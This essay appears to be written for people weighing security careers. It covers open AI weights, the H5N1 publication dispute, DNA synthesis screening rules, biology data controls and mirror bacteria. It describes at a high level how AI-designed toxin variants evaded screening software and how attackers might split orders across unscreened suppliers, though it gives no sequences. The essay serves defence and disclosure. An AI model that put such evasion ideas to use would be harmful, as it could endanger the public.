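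Safety research outside AI companies also depends partly on open weights. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what happens inside it or retrain it, rather than only seeing its answers to their questions. AISI says that some of its work on model transparency requires this access. Developers could instead give trusted researchers access to closed models, but the companies would then choose who gets to study them, and they might never choose a small university group.

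### How much do frontier developers still publish?

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and sometimes released the code. The leading American developers are now more selective in what they release, at least about weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, but kept the weights private. Google has released the weights of its Gemma models but not of its main Gemini models.

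Meta has changed direction on open models more than once. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it reportedly planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Chinese companies have been the main source of strong open models, but some of them have changed direction too. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently been moving towards closed releases.

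It is harder to tell how much research on building more capable models these companies still publish. They do publish some safety research. For example, Anthropic-affiliated researchers co-wrote the report of the August 2026 experiment with automated researchers. The companies have also described their security failures in some detail. Bostrom favoured roughly this mixture, with more openness about safety than about capability. But companies also have commercial reasons to choose it, so their choice does not show that they weighed the risks as he did.

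If developers are becoming more secretive, their unpublished methods are worth more to a thief, and security staff would have more to protect. Rivals could still learn those methods by hiring the people who know them.

### When does the objection hold?

The objection is most convincing when a company has already released a model, open developers can match it within a few months, and the people who might misuse it can wait. A criminal group that wants help with fraud has little reason to steal a model from a frontier developer if it can download one nearly as good a few months later. Most such groups also could not defeat strong security, so the release of open weights matters far more for them than theft.

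The argument that open research limits what security can achieve is much less convincing when a state wants an unreleased model or an unpublished method. States could also benefit most from being a few months ahead, because they have the computers to run many copies of a model for further research. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model at the time. A state that stole one of those closed models would gain an advantage it could not have got by downloading an open model at the time.

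Someone considering a security job can therefore ask what the work would protect. Keeping the weights secret for a model that has been publicly available for two months may achieve little. Work that prevents tampering, contains AI agents or protects unreleased research is useful even if open models stay only four months behind. These jobs often overlap because the same access controls can stop someone from copying or altering weights.

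How much open AI research limits security could change while a person is still in the job. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, thieves would lose a free alternative to stealing, and preventing theft would matter more. If a Chinese developer released a model as capable as Mythos, any security team guarding an equivalent model would have much less to protect.

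## Does open publication in biology limit what security can achieve?

Security teams cannot withdraw biological information that is already public, and biologists have shared their results openly for much longer than AI companies have. GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, opened in 1982 and holds the genomes of many dangerous pathogens. In 2002, researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private groups began trying to prevent the misuse of made-to-order DNA, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA have been public for more than two decades.

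Dangerous knowledge also stays dangerous for longer in biology than in most software, which makes publication look worse. A company can patch a web browser, but the nearest equivalent for the human immune system is a vaccine, and even a fast one takes months. Unlike stolen model weights, a pathogen's genome stays useful to an attacker for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. This is bad news about findings that biologists have already published, but it is also a stronger reason to protect the unpublished ones.

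Turning published information into a weapon is still very hard. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants thought that making a usable biological weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI, because production, storage and delivery all take different skills. Language models also often gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study, according to a SecureBio and RAND analysis listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. New publications probably matter most to people who already have a laboratory and some training.

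### The dispute over the bird-flu papers

In 2011, two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*.

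The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. In December 2011, the board made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government created a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. No such system existed, and the government did not set one up before the dispute ended.

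Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work in January 2012, but it lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in March to consider revised versions and new information, and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, both with the methods included.

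Nobody was clearly in charge. The board gave advice, the editors made the final decision, and a Dutch export office could have blocked one paper but not the other. By the time anyone tried to keep the results secret, Fouchier had already described his at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers, editors and colleagues had read the papers. Even perfect computer security would have protected the files but not what these people already knew.

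Supporters of publication thought the findings would help health officials recognise a dangerous virus in birds. Critics doubted that surveillance was good enough for officials to use them. No publicly known attack has drawn on either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because biological attacks are very rare anyway, for reasons the Livermore participants could not explain.

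Risky research is easiest to stop before it starts, when there are no results to hide and no scientist has spent years on the work. American policy has moved in that direction. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes rules from July 2026 that deny federal money to "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society. Institutions must review all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, including work that nobody had thought risky.

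Reviewers have to predict what an experiment will find, which is difficult. If they are too cautious, they will block useful work on vaccines, but if they are too relaxed, the country will again be left, as in 2011, with a finished paper and no good options for dealing with it. Reviewers therefore need to know the biology well enough to disagree with the scientist proposing the experiment.

### What is left for security staff to protect

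The 2019 argument for security careers was mostly about notes on gaps in the world's defences. There is more than that to guard:

- the results of tests showing which DNA companies let dangerous orders through
- unpublished experimental data on dangerous pathogens
- records of suspicious orders and of the customers who placed them
- the software that controls DNA synthesis machines and automated laboratories

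Tampering is a threat even when the underlying biology is public. If an intruder deletes an entry from a list of dangerous sequences, companies may sell DNA they would otherwise have refused, even if the sequence has been in GenBank for thirty years.

Commercial theft matters too. One Livermore participant said countries such as China often target biotechnology for industrial espionage, probably for economic advantage, although some of what they steal could help a weapons programme. Two American bills from September 2026 would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to help protect biotechnology companies and genetic databases, according to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If they pass, some of the new work would suit people with a conventional security background.

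### How DNA sellers check their orders

In synthesis screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what customers order and who they are. Because the information is already public, screening tries to control the step from a computer file to physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA companies one of the few chokepoints between the two.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen DNA orders. Software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA. The match alone does little to settle that decision, because a vaccine researcher at a university may have an excellent reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

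The names of the most dangerous pathogens are public, but companies that screen DNA orders have reasons to keep parts of their screening lists confidential, such as which sequences they look for and how close a match has to be. Someone with the full list could check a design against it before ordering. However, confidentiality also makes it hard for outside scientists to see what the list has missed. Customers such as drug companies may not want anyone to read their designs either. SecureDNA, a screening service co-founded by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, uses cryptography to protect both the list and the orders. It compares scrambled versions of the two, so neither side has to reveal its data to the other. Other screening tools are open source, which makes them cheap to adopt and easy to inspect, but attackers can study them as well.

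Many large companies voluntarily screen orders under a shared industry protocol. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. His company would benefit from a law requiring competitors to screen too, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel also wants enough uncertainty that an attacker "can't easily identify which providers might let an order through".

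If 80% of DNA synthesis companies screen orders, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of success (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If a refusal has no consequences, the attacker can try elsewhere, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 81% (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the attacker, the chance stays at 28%. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order directly from one of them. Reporting suspicious orders and keeping the names of weak companies secret can therefore matter as much as better screening software.

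Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. Securing these machines is a fairly normal engineering problem, similar to stopping an AI chip from running unapproved software. Yet Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time". They are recruiting for this kind of work, so they have a reason to point out the gap. But their claim is much more specific than most claims about talent shortages, and a single example of someone doing this work full-time would disprove it.

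### The law in late 2026

American rules on screening DNA orders have changed several times. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that the framework be replaced within months, but the replacement was 15 months late. In the meantime, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would soon have to judge sequences by what they do, and that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do so.

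The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

- Anyone using federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. They must keep records for at least eight years.
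- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screening tools and suppliers.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to hire people who understand the rules.

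The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could change it. NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter screening, wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

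Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that several biosecurity experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA qualified praise in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt worried about orders too short for the rules to cover and about attackers who split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers don't cover those already in laboratories. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

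Britain has published guidance on screening but does not require it by law. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering legislating, possibly by amending existing laws.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It includes new biosecurity safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that the act was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it on 7 October 2026. In June, EU governments agreed on a position on a companion directive about modified microorganisms and organ processing. The National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026) does not mention DNA screening in its description of the directive.

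About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so American and European laws would not cover a large part of the market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for companies with many American customers, but much less so for those that sell mostly at home.

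### How researchers found and repaired a flaw in screening

Most screening software checks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI tools for protein design can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape and function. This could produce a harmful protein whose sequence no longer resembles any known dangerous one.

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began studying whether AI-altered toxins could evade DNA screening before a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), they used AI to alter one well-known toxin, and virtually all the altered versions passed the screening used by four DNA companies. A White House biosecurity official at the workshop told them they probably didn't want to distribute the paper. They withheld it and recruited people who build and use screening tools to help fix the flaw.

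Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, describe the larger study that followed:

1. They used freely available AI software to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. This was all on computers, and they made none of the proteins.
2. Computer models estimated which designs were most likely to work like the originals.
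3. The team ran the designs through four screening tools, which missed thousands of them.
4. Tool makers changed their software, and the team tested it again.

After the repairs, the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work, which is a large improvement. But nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked, so the 3% that got through might include many harmful proteins or none. Some co-authors came from organisations that make or use the tools, so they were partly assessing their own repairs. The 97% figure is also for the design methods available at the time. One outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that do not yet exist.

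*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the designs. Researchers who want the data apply to IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biosecurity standards. IBBIS checks who they are, where they work and what they plan to do before granting access, and sets stricter conditions for more sensitive files. This system, called managed access, is close to what the journal editors asked for in 2012 and did not get. Microsoft has given IBBIS money to keep the system running.

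The team deliberately borrowed from the way security researchers handle software flaws, though the two cases differ in important ways.

| | A typical software flaw | The screening flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The software's maker | Officials, tool makers and DNA companies |
| Delay before publication | Often about 90 days | About two years |
| What the repair does | Usually removes the flaw | Catches most of the known designs |
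| What stays private | Usually very little | The designs and other sensitive files |
| Who is at risk if someone skips the update | Mostly that user | Potentially everyone |

The last row is the most troubling because a DNA company that ignores a screening update could endanger people with no connection to it, whereas a company that ignores a browser update mainly endangers itself. Secret repairs work best when a small group can reach nearly every defender, which was possible here because few organisations make screening tools. But repairing those tools doesn't reduce the risk from companies that don't screen at all.

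A year later, the fix already looked incomplete. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures, and that new ways of assembling DNA from short pieces mean companies can no longer rely on checking gene-length orders alone. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote both the Science paper and the Sentinel article, now leads Sentinel's work on DNA security. Sentinel says it would give screening a lower priority if technology made it much less useful. That probably matters to anyone planning a whole career around today's screening methods, although skill at finding ways past a check would still be useful elsewhere.

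### Should some data be off limits to AI?

Screening happens after someone has a design. Some researchers want to act earlier by limiting the data AI models learn from. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins and colleagues proposed in *Science* a scale of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would remain open. The tightest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how to make viruses more dangerous. Approved researchers could work with this data on secure computers.

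The focus on new data makes sense, because it is too late to hide what has already been published. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of genomes released in 2025, it left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public virus sequences. Evo 2's developers could not stop this, because anyone could download the model's weights. New experimental measurements are easier to restrict, because they can be expensive to produce and only a few laboratories have them at first.

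Some scientists think limits on data would do more harm than good. In the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), one speaker, Naik, notes that dangerous agents such as anthrax and Ebola already exist and need no engineering. She says an attacker has "multiple different avenues", so such limits might only stop good research. Another speaker, Adlakha, complains that India's data security rules do not define how to assess benefits, which makes it hard to tell whether a restriction is worthwhile.

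Naik's objection is strong against limits on ordinary genomic data. It is weaker against controls on data that could help someone make a pathogen worse than anything in nature, since we can learn little about that danger from the existence of anthrax. But the two kinds of data will be hard to separate, because the same measurement might help one team predict the next flu strain and another team design it. Controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. A system that took three weeks to approve each user would have delayed them when infections were growing fastest.

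Managed access also gives attackers a valuable target. At the same workshops, Adlakha said to expect data breaches in anything digital. Naik suggested imagining the worst that could happen, finding ten ways to make it less likely, and then weighing the remaining danger against the benefits of the database. This is ordinary security planning, and it needs people who can work with biologists to protect the data while keeping it easy enough to use that researchers don't make copies on their own laptops.

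Governments have not settled the question. The Straits Times reported that Britain was considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and institutions that hold large genomic datasets, but had not announced a rule.

### Why scientists published the warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists took the opposite approach to a different danger, warning in *Science* that mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They also released a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life and had changed their minds. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support such attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

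Publishing a warning about mirror bacteria might give a malicious person the idea of making them. But nobody could make them at the time, and the authors thought it would take at least a decade and a great deal of money and skill. The people most likely to succeed were well-meaning scientists who did not know about the danger. A secret warning could not have reached all of them, or the students who might join their laboratories five years later.

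The timing was also much better than in the H5N1 bird-flu dispute, where the board was deciding what to do with finished results. The mirror-life authors could still ask people not to do the research. That was the defence, and publishing the reasons was the way to get people to agree to it.

The decision to publish does not show that openness is generally safer, because a warning about something an ordinary laboratory could make next month would need different treatment. If the authors have overestimated the danger, useful research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, might also lose support, though they said they did not want to restrict it. But critics can read the 300-page analysis and challenge it, which they could not do if it had stayed private.

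### How secrecy makes it harder to join the field

A reader of *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* complained that much of the field's knowledge is in private documents and group chats, so newcomers struggle to find out what people are thinking about. A student who wants to work on respirators can read about filters and masks, but may find only vague statements about which threats experts consider most likely. The student then has to interview with someone who has read the private documents.

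Sharing research privately instead of publishing it favours people with connections. Someone who meets the right researcher at a conference may be invited to a shared document, while an equally able person in another country never learns that it exists. Newcomers may also waste months repeating unpublished work, and employers have fewer public writings by which to judge outsiders.

Not all of this is deliberate. The same reader admitted having dozens of unpublished blog posts and drafts. People who are short of time don't write things up, and outsiders can't easily tell whether work is unpublished because it is dangerous or because it is unfinished. The essay encourages organisations to publish short articles on topics that need work, while accepting that much of the subject is sensitive.

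Secrecy also makes it hard for experts to check each other's work. The essay reports an estimate that four kinds of defence could remove almost 95% of existential risk from engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, but it does not say who made the estimate or how. A reader choosing a career cannot tell whether the number came from a careful private analysis or a guess.

Even some of the specialist participants at Livermore doubted official claims about other countries' weapons programmes because they could find no public evidence for them. Officials may have good classified evidence, but they cannot show it to sceptical colleagues who lack a clearance. One participant pointed to the State Department's reports on chemical weapons, which give enough detail for a public discussion without revealing classified information. Others suggested a think tank where people could study biological weapons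 over a longer period.

Organisations outside government could similarly publish their reasoning and priorities while withholding details that would help an attacker. The screening study did this, and so, to some extent, does Sentinel when it says which problems nobody is working on. Newcomers who want to show their ability could start with a subject such as customer checks or protective equipment, where a public article is unlikely to help an attacker, and ask an experienced researcher to read anything more sensitive before they post it.
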